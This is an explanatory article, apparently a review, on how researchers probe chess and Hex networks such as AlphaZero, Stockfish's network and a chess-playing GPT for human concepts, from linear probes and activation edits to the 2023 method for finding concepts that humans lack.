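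The contrast is also weaker than it looks because an untrained network starts at the maximum possible entropy, so AlphaZero's entropy could only go down. Its final level depends partly on the training method, which adds randomness to self-play games to encourage exploration. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's late preference for 1. d4 because the training games are quick and partly random. A more informative difference is that AlphaZero took up 1. d4 and 1. e4 at about the same time, whereas human players went through a long period dominated by 1. e4 before 1. d4 gained ground in the early twentieth century.

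### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, provided evidence that doesn't depend on probes or Stockfish's formulas. The researchers took four checkpoints from a single training run and had successive checkpoints play each other in three 100-game matches. Kramnik studied the games and wrote down how the two sides differed before seeing the study's other results.

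| Match (training steps) | Later version's record | What Kramnik saw |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 v 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version has a crude understanding of material and misjudges exchanges in complex positions |
| 32,000 v 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The earlier version underestimates attacks and long-term sacrifices against it, and overestimates its own attacks |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version judges better which attacks will succeed, so it can accept sacrificed material, defend and win |

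The last record adds up to 80 games, so the published article must contain an error. If the missing 20 games were draws, the later version scored 72%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 164 Elo points.

Kramnik's account matches the value regression, with material coming first and king safety becoming the main theme later. The agreement is useful because he was judging whole games by his own standards. But it is one person's reading of one training run, and he seems to have known which side was supposed to be stronger, since his comments refer to the versions by their step numbers. He also found the 64,000-step version somewhat better than its predecessor at everything, which makes it harder to attribute its wins to one concept.

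In the preprint, the researchers also tested a broader claim from his assessment, that AlphaZero acquires tactical skill (calculating short, forcing sequences) before positional skill (building long-term advantages). Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in tactical play and 343 in positional play. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123. By the Elo formula, the first gap is worth about one extra point per 100 games and the second between three and four. The researchers call the difference marginal. The pattern also doesn't fit the claim very well, because positional gains should have caught up in the second period if tactics came first, but tactical gains stayed ahead. The main text of the published article leaves this test out.

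### What repeats from one training run to the next

The researchers trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting parameters (seeds) to see which results were specific to a single run. Besides the probe scores, the order in which concepts gain weight in the value regression holds across three runs, and AlphaZero rapidly adopted standard openings in several runs.

Different training runs end up preferring different openings. The best example is the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Strong players today consider the traditional reply, 3...a6, and the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, equally good. Kramnik was the first to champion the Berlin at the top level. The table gives the probability of each reply in four fully trained networks.

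| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Each network strongly favors one of the two replies, and the runs split evenly between them. McGrath and colleagues take this as support for the human view that neither reply is clearly better. The training loop probably amplifies small differences. If the search happens to visit 3...a6 slightly more often, training raises that move's probability, and the next search visits it even more. Eventually the other move disappears from the games.

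The split shows the risk of comparing human history with a single run. Chess players considered the Berlin defence slightly inferior for many years and came to appreciate it only recently, while one AlphaZero run adopted it after about 100,000 steps. A researcher with only that run might conclude that AlphaZero quickly found what took people generations, and a researcher with only run 1 might conclude that it shared the older human preference.

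In the preprint, the researchers caution that the step at which a concept appears depends on the training settings, which were the same for every run in the study. Each training step draws 4,096 positions from a store of the latest million, taking at most 30 from any one game, and the machines that generate games switch to the newest network every 1,000 steps. Training therefore draws about 4.1 million positions between switches, four times as many as the store holds at once. How often the network sees the same position depends on how quickly the machines supply new games. With more machines, a larger store or a different number of simulations per move, the same concepts would probably appear at other steps. Converting the steps to a share of training doesn't solve this problem, because the million-step length was also an arbitrary choice. The order in which concepts appear is easier to compare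 with other programs than the step numbers are.

### Whether the order appears in other programs

The closest comparison is Hammersborg and Strümke's *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022). They trained one self-play program on a 4 by 5 board and another on a 6 by 6 board, then probed both for four yes-or-no concepts. No archive of human games exists for these boards, so they built their test sets from games between checkpoints of their programs.

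On the 4 by 5 board, concepts appeared in an order similar to AlphaZero's. The network first represented a material advantage, then an attack on the opponent's queen (after about 30 of 100 training rounds), and then a mating attack (after about 50). Hammersborg and Strümke offer an explanation for why material comes first, which would also apply to full-size chess. A program that moves almost at random wins only by accidental checkmate, which is more likely with extra pieces because they control more squares. Counting pieces is therefore a simple way to predict the winner before a program has learned anything else.

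Their second program, which played on a 6 by 6 board, complicates the comparison because probes could detect both material advantage and mate threats before training began. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and to its residual connections, which carry information about the board through the untrained layers. Probing therefore can't show when in training these two concepts first appeared in that network. Unlike the larger program, the smaller one only weakly represented whether the player to move was in check throughout training, although it learned to draw nearly every game, the correct result with best play. A linear probe can thus fail to find a concept in a strong player even when the concept seems essential to people.

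The same two researchers probed Leela's T30 network on the full-size board and found that it also developed much as AlphaZero did. This suggests that the pattern is not specific to DeepMind's runs, but it provides little evidence about networks with a different design.

Evidence from outside chess and self-play is more about when concepts appear than the order in which they appear. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked two planning concepts in an agent that learned by trial and error. Both were largely in place within the first 50 million of 250 million training interactions and improved slightly afterwards. The correct values of these concepts depend on what the agent does next, so they change as its behaviour changes, and the researchers had to rebuild the test data for each checkpoint. Stockfish's king safety score for a position is the same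 at every checkpoint, which makes AlphaZero's timeline easier to interpret.

The clearest disagreement comes from Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* followed an AlphaZero-style program through 21 checkpoints and found that simple and complex patterns developed in parallel, with no obvious order. Even information about which cells touch became readable at about the same time as the patterns that depend on it.

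The games may differ. All the Hex concepts concern connecting pieces or blocking connections, and none is as easy to compute and as useful for predicting the winner as a material count is in chess. The number of checkpoints could also matter. If AlphaZero's million training steps were divided into 20 equal intervals, the first checkpoint after the start would fall at step 50,000. By then material, king safety, threats and mobility have all gained weight and much of the change in the openings has happened, so AlphaZero's concepts would also seem to arrive together.

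The Hex study tested behaviour with positions that the program could win only by using a concept correctly. The program started to improve on these tests before probes could read the concepts from its network, and it passed them with search before its policy head could do so alone. The search probably finds the winning moves first, and the network then learns them by imitating the search. McGrath and colleagues studied only AlphaZero's network, so they could not have found this order, and their dates mark when the network had learned a concept. AlphaZero's search may have been exploiting threats or exposed kings some time earlier.

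## Tests since 2022 of whether networks use what probes can read

A probe detects only a correlation, so even if it predicts king safety well, AlphaZero's moves may not depend on king safety. The probe may be reading a confounder, some other quantity that usually accompanies king safety. Or the layer may encode king safety, but no later layer uses it.

A probe can score high by reading something correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. Suppose a layer represents whether the enemy queen can be taken but not whether it is pinned to its king. If the two agreed in 95% of a balanced test set, a probe for the pin could score 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9 without reading the pin. In the published version of their study, McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. Methods for studying causes existed, but they require researchers to assume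 a graph of which quantities influence which, and McGrath and colleagues didn't want to rely on one that might misrepresent the network.

### The pinned queen

The obvious test is to change one concept, hold everything else fixed and see whether the network's output changes. Chess rarely allows this. For example, suppose it is White's move and a white rook on e1 pins a black queen on e7 to the king on e8, with nothing else on the e-file. There are several ways to end the pin, but each also changes something else about the position.

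| Change to the board | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Remove the rook | White loses about five pawns' worth of material and can no longer take the queen |
| Move the rook to d1 | White can no longer take the queen, and the rook's mobility changes |
| Move the black king to f8 | Black gives up castling, and king safety changes |
| Add a black pawn on e5 | Black gains a pawn, and the pawn shields the queen |

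If the value head's output shifts after one of these changes, the cause may be the pin, the material, or king safety.

Editing the activations directly avoids having to move a piece, but it can create activations that no real position produces. If a researcher subtracts the probe's direction for "the queen is pinned" from a layer, the rest of the layer still encodes a rook, a queen and a king lined up on an open file, which in a real position would mean a pin. In AlphaZero, the subtraction can also push some activations below zero, which the ReLU step normally prevents. The later blocks were trained only on activations from real positions, so their response to any others is unpredictable. If the output changes, the edit may simply have broken the network, and if it stays the same, the later blocks may have worked out the pin again from the positions of the pieces.

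### Probes and forced wins in Hex

Researchers can also test a network through its play, by building positions that a player wins only by using the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, the study of Hex, applied both this test and probing to the strongest of a set of publicly available AlphaZero-style agents for a 9 by 9 board. Pieces in Hex never move or leave the board, so the concepts are patterns of cells.

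The researchers chose nine concepts that Hex guides teach. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Three larger patterns (crescent, trapezoid and span) work the same way in the middle of the board, and another connects a piece to an edge. Two concern ladders, in which an attacker and a defender push along an edge. The last two are dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which a player can make dead.

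The researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept by placing its pattern at different positions on an empty board and adding random enemy pieces. In the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's own pieces so that a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. They reported each probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe trained on the scrambled boards described earlier. For example, a probe with 90% accuracy has a selectivity of only 0.05 if its scrambled counterpart reaches 85%.

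The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells and Black loses unless it replies in the other. Dead and captured cells have no winning reply, so the researchers let the agent play on against itself and checked that it didn't waste a move on such a cell.

By the end of training, the agent could win with every connecting pattern, and the probes could read these patterns too. Pass rates began to climb about halfway through training. The agent could use the bridge pattern about 60% of the way through, although the correct move's score had been rising relative to the other moves for some time before that. The probes read patterns best in the final layers when a pattern was enough to win at once, and in the middle layers when it was only useful in the long run. The researchers suggest, without testing either idea, that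 patterns which decide the next move may sit closer to the output, or may need more layers because they involve more of the board.

The agent with search started passing the tests before probes could read the concepts. The researchers dated each start by a 5% rise over the baseline. Pass rates and probe accuracies are on different scales, so the length of the gap depends partly on that threshold. Probes read the ladder patterns easily, but with low selectivity, because they did nearly as well on scrambled boards. The researchers think this is because the patterns sit along the edges and can take few forms.

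Probes read dead cells less well than the connecting patterns, and the fully trained agent still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. The researchers suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the result, since its training rewards only winning. So a concept can be provably correct and useful to people but matter little to a very strong player.

The behavioural tests also have a weakness. Every connecting test requires the agent to stop an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so one general habit could pass them all. The researchers point out that pass rates differ somewhat between concepts, which would be odd if a single habit were responsible, but they concede that the rates are similar. They also did not check whether the agent misplays the boards on which a probe misclassifies the concept. That check would have linked the probing and behavioural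 evidence more closely, though it would still have shown only a correlation.

### Stockfish's neural network

Stockfish 14.1 could score a position with either its hand-written formula or a neural network, so researchers could compare the network with human concepts by running both on the same positions. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) did this in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, using 100,000 positions from Leela's training data. Their concepts were the formula's 13 terms and simpler ones such as doubled pawns and connected rooks.

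Stockfish's network is much smaller than AlphaZero's because the engine has to run it on a very large number of positions. One large shared layer processes the input, and one of eight small sub-networks, chosen by the number of pieces left, processes the result. Pálsson and Björnsson probed only the input and the first hidden layer, because the computation splits after that. Every concept was easier to read from the first hidden layer than from the input.

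They then fitted a weighted sum of the 13 terms to the network's output, much as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero's value head, and measured each term's importance with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. Suppose material alone explains 50% of the variation in the output, mobility alone 30%, and both together 60%. Material adds 0.5 if it is counted first and 0.3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Mobility adds 0.3 or 0.1, so its value is 0.2, and the two values add up to 0.6. The table gives the values for eight of the terms.

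| Stockfish term | Neural network | Hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The values for all 13 terms add up to 1.00 for the formula, as expected for a sum of those terms, and to 0.75 for the network. The network's total doesn't fit the article's statement that the terms explain less than half of the variation in its output. The two figures may come from different calculations, or one may be wrong. Either way, the human terms leave a good part of the network's evaluation unexplained.

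For some concepts, the probe results match this measure of importance. The probe for "winnable" did more than four times better on the first hidden layer than on the input, and "winnable" ranks second in importance. The probe for space barely improved, and space hardly affects the output. King safety scored low on both measures, which might suggest that the network does not use it.

Pálsson and Björnsson reached a different conclusion after examining positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network evaluated the attack more realistically. The network also handled forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote better. It therefore seems to assess king safety in its own way, with the low scores reflecting differences from a programmer's formula. The result resembles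 the 12 positions in which AlphaZero's probe was more accurate than Stockfish 8.

The positions are also relevant to why such networks can detect threats without searching. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, McGrath and colleagues attributed AlphaZero's ability to do this to its learning a policy and a value at the same time. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so learning to predict moves can't be necessary for detecting threats.

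None of this directly links the probes to the output. The Shapley values compare concepts with the network's final score without using its activations. A concept can be readable in the first layer and correlated with the score even if the network doesn't use the concept to compute the score.

### Retraining an engine without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson next examined whether probe accuracy reveals how much a concept matters, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They compared a linear probe, a set of decision trees, and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The linear probe had a penalty on large weights that, unlike McGrath and colleagues', doesn't push weights to zero.

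They first tested the probes on a case where they knew the answer. They trained an autoencoder, a separate network that compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuilt it almost perfectly. Since the rebuilding uses only those 32 numbers, they must contain everything in the result, including whether White has a queen. As training went on, the linear probe got worse at detecting the queen from the 32 numbers, even though the rebuilt positions became more accurate. The neural probe followed the true trend much better. Anyone relying on the linear probe would have concluded that the network was losing information about the queen.

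The drop in linear probe scores in AlphaZero's later layers could have the same cause. The autoencoder is an extreme case, though, since AlphaZero's layers have far more capacity.

In their main experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson measured each concept's importance by playing games. They trained Stockfish 15.1's network once normally and six more times with one concept missing from the training data. To remove the bishop pair, for example, they discarded every position in which only one side had both bishops. Removing a concept eliminated at most a little under 14% of the data. Each of the six resulting engines then played 9,000 games against the normal one.

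| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept, a control, had no effect, as expected. The handicaps also changed how the engines valued pieces in sensible ways. The engine never exposed to a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, and the one never exposed to a queen advantage undervalued the queen by about half a pawn.

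Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair in the normal network about equally well, but training a network without the bishop pair lowered its Elo rating more than twice as much as training one without the knight pair. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy correlated moderately with Elo loss. The correlation was higher when Pálsson and Björnsson replaced accuracy with the drop in accuracy between the normal network and the network trained without the concept.

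| Probe | Accuracy in the normal network | Drop when the concept is missing from training | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

They recommend neural probes and, where retraining is possible, the comparison in the middle column. The evidence is better for the comparison than for the neural probe. With only six concepts, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.97, so it can't be distinguished from 0.69 or even zero. The interval for 0.92 is about 0.43 to 0.99.

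They fitted a line to five of the six concepts, used it to predict the Elo loss for the sixth, and repeated this for each concept. Predictions from accuracy alone missed by 8.8 to 9.8 points on average. Guessing the mean of the other five would miss by 10.2, so accuracy alone barely helped. Predictions from the neural probe's drop in accuracy missed by only 3.7.

Comparing with an untrained network didn't help, but this doesn't count against the baselines in the AlphaZero study. They test only whether training made a concept easier to read, which can happen without the concept being worth many Elo points.

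Elo loss is also an imperfect measure of importance. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that discarding positions with a bishop-pair advantage also discards whatever else tends to occur in those positions. And because the experiment changes the training data, it shows that an engine plays worse when it hasn't seen certain positions, but not that a particular set of activations in the normal engine affects its evaluation.

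### Moving pieces inside a chess-playing GPT

To show that a network uses information a probe can read, researchers have to change the network's activations. Pálsson and Björnsson cite discouraging earlier results from other fields. In some studies, removing a concept with the help of a probe left some of it behind and damaged other useful information. In others, later layers recovered what researchers had removed.

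Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a preprint without peer review, had more success with a transformer built like a small language model. They trained it on 94 million online games to predict the next token, with separate tokens for the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The model never sees a board and has to infer where the pieces are from the moves so far. It learned to imitate games by players from beginners to masters and is not superhuman. Davis and colleagues report that 99.9% of its moves are legal but do not report its playing strength.

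They trained linear probes to say what stands on each square, with 13 options (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing). The probes were 95% accurate at their best, in layers six to eight of 12. Davis and colleagues then used the probe's weights to edit the model. They found the square the model was about to name, took the direction that stands for the piece on that square, and subtracted it from the activations x:

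x → x − γw, with γ = 0.5 × ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ / ‖w‖

Here w holds the probe's weights for that piece on that square, and LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling of its activations. The factor γ makes the edit half as long as the rescaled activations. Smaller edits did little, and edits ten times larger made the model produce nonsense.

Davis and colleagues tested whether an edit that removes a piece makes the model's output fit the resulting board, by measuring the share of its probability that falls on legal moves. Without the edit, the model gave 99.7% of its probability to moves that were legal on the real board, and 41.0% to moves that would still be legal without the piece. After the edit, the second figure rose to 88.8%.

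A control tested whether any edit would break the network. Random edits of the same magnitude left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe's edits left it unchanged 0.05% of the time, so the direction of the edit mattered. The model still produced mostly legal moves after the probe's edits. Adding the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game worked much worse, with only 62% of the probability going to moves that were legal on the later board. Even activations from a real position can therefore disrupt the model when added in the wrong place.

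The edit always targets the square the model was about to output, so an edit that only made that square less likely, without changing the rest of the encoded board, would also raise the score. One worked example suggests that the edits do more. After 1. e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% probability to taking the d5 pawn. Davis and colleagues moved two black pawns at once, adding the directions for pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracting those for pawns on d5 and e7, which blocked White's e4 pawn. The model then gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn, as it should on the new board. A systematic test of such indirect effects would be more convincing than a single example.

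Edits to the encoded board had the most effect between layers three and seven and less after that, although probe accuracy peaked at layers seven and eight. Davis and colleagues suggest that late edits come after the model has already used the encoded board to choose a move. If so, probe accuracy can peak as the model is ceasing to use the information.

Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The abstract gives success rates of 88% for the linear probes and 41% for the autoencoders. But the model also scores 41% with no edit, so the autoencoder edits brought practically no improvement. Davis and colleagues attribute this to the training, which never requires a feature to correspond to one piece on one square. The low number of active features may also have contributed,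 since only about 14 of the 12,288 were active at a time and a chess position can have 32 pieces. Other autoencoder designs might do better.

### Ranking the evidence

These studies support a ranking of three levels of evidence that a network uses a concept.

| Level | What researchers show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe reads the concept better than it can from the input, an untrained network or scrambled boards | The probe may read a confounder, or the network may not use the information |
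| Decodable and behaviourally matched | The program also plays correctly where only the concept wins | A more general habit may explain the play, or the search may supply the concept |
| Causally effective | Editing the concept's direction changes the output as expected, and random edits of the same size don't | The edit may change other concepts too, or work by a route the network doesn't normally use |

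The probe results for AlphaZero and for Stockfish's network belong on the first level, though the correlation between the concepts and the output adds some support in Stockfish's case. The connecting patterns in Hex belong on the second level. Retraining doesn't fit neatly on any level because it tests the effect of the training data.

Only the edits to the chess GPT reach the third level, and they involve the weakest player and the simplest concepts. Any model that predicts legal moves needs to track where the pieces are, so it's not surprising that it uses this information. King safety in a superhuman engine is harder to test. Schut and colleagues amplified concepts inside AlphaZero in 2023, and others have steered features in Leela, but neither could check the result as directly as Davis and colleagues did. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal once a bishop disappears, but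 not how much an evaluation should change when the king becomes a little less safe and everything else stays the same.

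## The 2023 method for finding concepts that humans lack

Nearly all the experiments so far began with a concept that somebody had already named, so they could only find what people knew to look for. In 2023, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They write M for what a machine represents and H for what people represent, so these concepts are M − H. The 2021 probes searched the overlap of M and H, which contains concepts that AlphaZero and human players share, such as king safety.

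The 2023 method defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps somebody solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. The method represents each concept as a vector with one weight for each activation in a layer. Under this definition, most of the weights should be zero, and a weaker player should be able to learn from positions that show the concept.

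M − H includes more than ideas that are new to people. Schut and colleagues say a machine might surpass people by calculating more, by reasoning in new ways with ideas people already have, or by knowing things people don't. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. A familiar idea therefore qualifies if AlphaZero uses it where human players wouldn't, and Schut and colleagues say the concepts they found are often of this sort.

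### Where two versions of AlphaZero disagree

Humans share most of the concepts that AlphaZero learns early, such as material, so Schut and colleagues looked for concepts it learned late. In the preprint, they compared the copy saved after 512,000 training steps with a version 75 Elo points stronger, which would be expected to score about 0.61 points a game against it. They went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two versions' policy heads ranked different moves first, which gave them 3,974 positions from 1,308 games.

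Some of these disagreements probably have nothing to do with a concept learned late, since two versions can also disagree because a position has two good moves, as with the two replies in the Ruy Lopez.

For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and took its preferred line, the sequence of moves and replies with the best value at every step. They compared this with a rejected line from the same search that had a lower value or fewer visits. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king on f8, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps the advantage. Here the preferred line begins with Qc1, and a rejected line could begin with the capture.

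Schut and colleagues call the concepts behind such plans dynamic because they show up over a sequence of positions, whereas the bishop pair is static because one position is enough to establish it. They consider three reasons why the search might prefer a line: it may increase something useful, such as piece activity, it may avoid something harmful, such as losing a piece, or the choice may be arbitrary. To exclude arbitrary choices, they drop pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, which should also remove some of the positions with two good moves.

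### Finding the vector

For one preferred line and one rejected line, the method solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|
such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of a layer's activations after t steps of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line, and v is the concept vector. The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected line at every step. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's weights pushes most of them to zero, as the penalty did in the 2021 probes.

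Suppose a layer has three activations and the lines are two steps long. Only the differences between the lines matter, so let the preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's be (2, 1, 0) after one step and (1, 3, −1) after two. The vector v = (0.4, 0.2, 0) scores the preferred line higher by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 at the first step and by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 at the second. No vector with a smaller sum of absolute weights scores the preferred line higher by at least 1 at both steps, and the third activation gets no weight.

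The lead of 1 is not in the published formula, which accepts a tie. A vector of zeros therefore meets every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. The researchers' code must rule this out somehow, probably by requiring a lead. The size of the lead doesn't matter much, because doubling it doubles every weight and leaves the direction unchanged.

If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed, and the solution is the same vector with every sign flipped. We therefore can't tell from the calculation whether AlphaZero is pursuing something or preventing it.

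One rejected line leaves too many possible answers, so Schut and colleagues add others that follow the preferred line for a few steps before departing from it. Each adds its own constraints:

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step t and every departure point j

They generally stop adding departures five steps before the end, so each rejected line is long enough to be informative. A preferred line of ten steps would then have five rejected lines, and the steps after each departure would give 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 comparisons. If the concept matters only to the player making the plan, they use only every second step.

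But there are 16,384 weights to choose, so some vector will almost always satisfy so few constraints, even if the labels "preferred" and "rejected" were swapped at random. (Minimising the weights then selects a solution with at most 40 nonzero weights.) Finding a vector for a position is therefore almost no evidence of a concept, and the evidence has to come from other positions.

Later work on the same kind of contrast suggests that most differences between good and bad lines don't hold in new positions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, gave language models four positions reached after Stockfish's best move and four reached after a weaker one, and asked for a feature, written as a short program, that was true only of the first group. They call many of the answers brittle. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" fitted the examples but was also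 true after the stronger side had lost its advantage. They scored each feature by its lowest accuracy across three sets: new good positions, new bad ones, and bad ones that closely resembled the good ones. Across eight models the average score was between 0.03 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect. It rose to between 0.17 and 0.30 when the models had to choose from features more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones.

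Those features describe the board, not a network's activations, so the scores don't transfer to AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues also have a partial defence, because their later departures resemble Press and Golubev's near misses. But all the departures start from the same position.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the method to Leela and tried to find something that preferred lines have in common. He trained a sparse dictionary on pairs of lines, then trained a single linear probe on the dictionary's features to recognise positions from preferred lines. The probe's precision was 0.584 and its recall 0.571, which would mean about 58% accuracy if the two kinds of position were equally common, against 50% for guessing. Features meant to hold only what the lines in a pair shared did nearly as well as those meant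 to hold the differences. This suggests that preferred lines have little in common that a linear probe can detect, which is consistent with the results of Schut and colleagues, who fit a separate vector for each plan.

### Checking the method on known concepts

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on static concepts with known labels. The datasets included which pieces are on the board, Stockfish's scoring terms, and the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles sorted by theme. They measured constraint accuracy, the share of constraints that a vector satisfies, and report averages of about 0.99 for pieces, 0.92 for the strategic puzzles and 0.76 for the Stockfish concepts.

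The 0.99 is not very informative, since AlphaZero's input marks every piece. If each constraint compares a position that has the concept with one that doesn't, guessing would score 0.5, so 0.76 is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Of these, the Stockfish terms are most like the broad judgements the method is supposed to uncover, and they have the lowest score.

High accuracy would not show that AlphaZero uses the direction, so the preprint adds a second test, concept amplification. This test strengthens a concept's vector in the activations and measures how the network's output changes. The edits to the chess GPT provide the same kind of evidence, but their results could be checked against a list of legal moves.

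Schut and colleagues conclude that the method finds good vectors from little data. Their validation reasonably supports this for concepts with labels, but it is weaker evidence for newly discovered vectors, which matter most. Those vectors have no labels to check them against, and they come from a different set of constraints. The researchers rely on two filters for them.

### Teachability

The first filter tests whether a weaker version of AlphaZero can learn from the concept. To find the concept's prototypes, Schut and colleagues first run the search on other positions and keep those where the vector again scores the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step. Some positions will pass by luck. If a line had ten steps and each comparison were an independent coin flip, one position in 1,024 would pass, or about four in a pool of 4,000. The real number would be higher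 because consecutive positions in a line are similar, so the comparisons aren't independent.

The student is a checkpoint from earlier in AlphaZero's training. Schut and colleagues choose the latest one that agrees with the final network's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then train it on some of the prototypes to reduce

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two networks give every move the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The student therefore learns to copy all of AlphaZero's move probabilities, including those of moves AlphaZero didn't rank first. The researchers then count how often the student and AlphaZero choose the same move on prototypes that the student hasn't seen.

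A student might improve after training on any of AlphaZero's moves, because AlphaZero is so much stronger. As a control, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In their published example, which uses the checkpoint from step 16,000, students that trained on prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than those that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students that trained on prototypes matched AlphaZero's choices on the concept as well as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

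However, students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. If a prototype set taught only its own concept, the gain should have been mostly limited to that concept. This suggests that prototypes are better teaching material in general, perhaps because they are sharper or because AlphaZero's preference is clearer in them. Training a student on one concept and testing it on another would help to separate this general benefit from learning the concept itself.

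The student's strength also matters. If it resembled the version from step 16,000 that Kramnik studied, it was close to a beginner. It may have disagreed with AlphaZero because it was bad at chess in general, and it could have learned something from the prototypes that any club player already knows. Passing this test shows that a vector picks out useful positions, but not that the idea in them is advanced.

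### From 1,000 candidates to about 17

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter then removed 27.1% of those left. About 1.75% of the original candidates passed both filters.

It is unclear exactly why 97.6% of the concepts fail the first filter. The published article attributes this to the rule that the student must agree with AlphaZero on under 20% of the prototypes. But a nearly untrained network would agree with AlphaZero on only a few per cent of positions, so almost every concept should have some checkpoint below the limit. The researchers must have added another condition, such as a minimum skill for the student or a minimum improvement, but the article doesn't give one.

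The claim that people lack these concepts rests mainly on the second filter, which nearly three-quarters of the remaining candidates pass.

### The novelty score

The idea behind the score is that a concept missing from human chess should be easier to build out of the activations from AlphaZero's games than from those of human games. Schut and colleagues collect a layer's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games in one table and on positions from grandmaster games in another. From each table they compute a set of perpendicular directions of length one, using a method called singular value decomposition. The first direction accounts for as much of the activations as one direction can, the second for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Call the directions aᵢ for AlphaZero's games and hᵢ for human games. The novelty score of a concept vector v is

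novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each sum runs over the first k directions, and each minimum is over the coefficients β or γ. The first term is the error in rebuilding v from human games and the second is the error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero's, so a positive score means that AlphaZero's games do better. (The article takes the directions from the matrix U, but since its tables have one row per position, they must come from the other matrix, V.)

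Because the directions are perpendicular, the formula simplifies to

novelty = Σ (v·aᵢ)² − Σ (v·hᵢ)²

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the first direction for AlphaZero's games is (0, 1) and the first for human games is (1, 0), the score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

The score depends on k, and Schut and colleagues accept a concept only if AlphaZero's games give the smaller error for every value of k they tried. This prevents them from choosing a k that happens to favor a concept. But the rule doesn't require a minimum margin, so a concept can pass even when the human directions reconstruct it almost as well.

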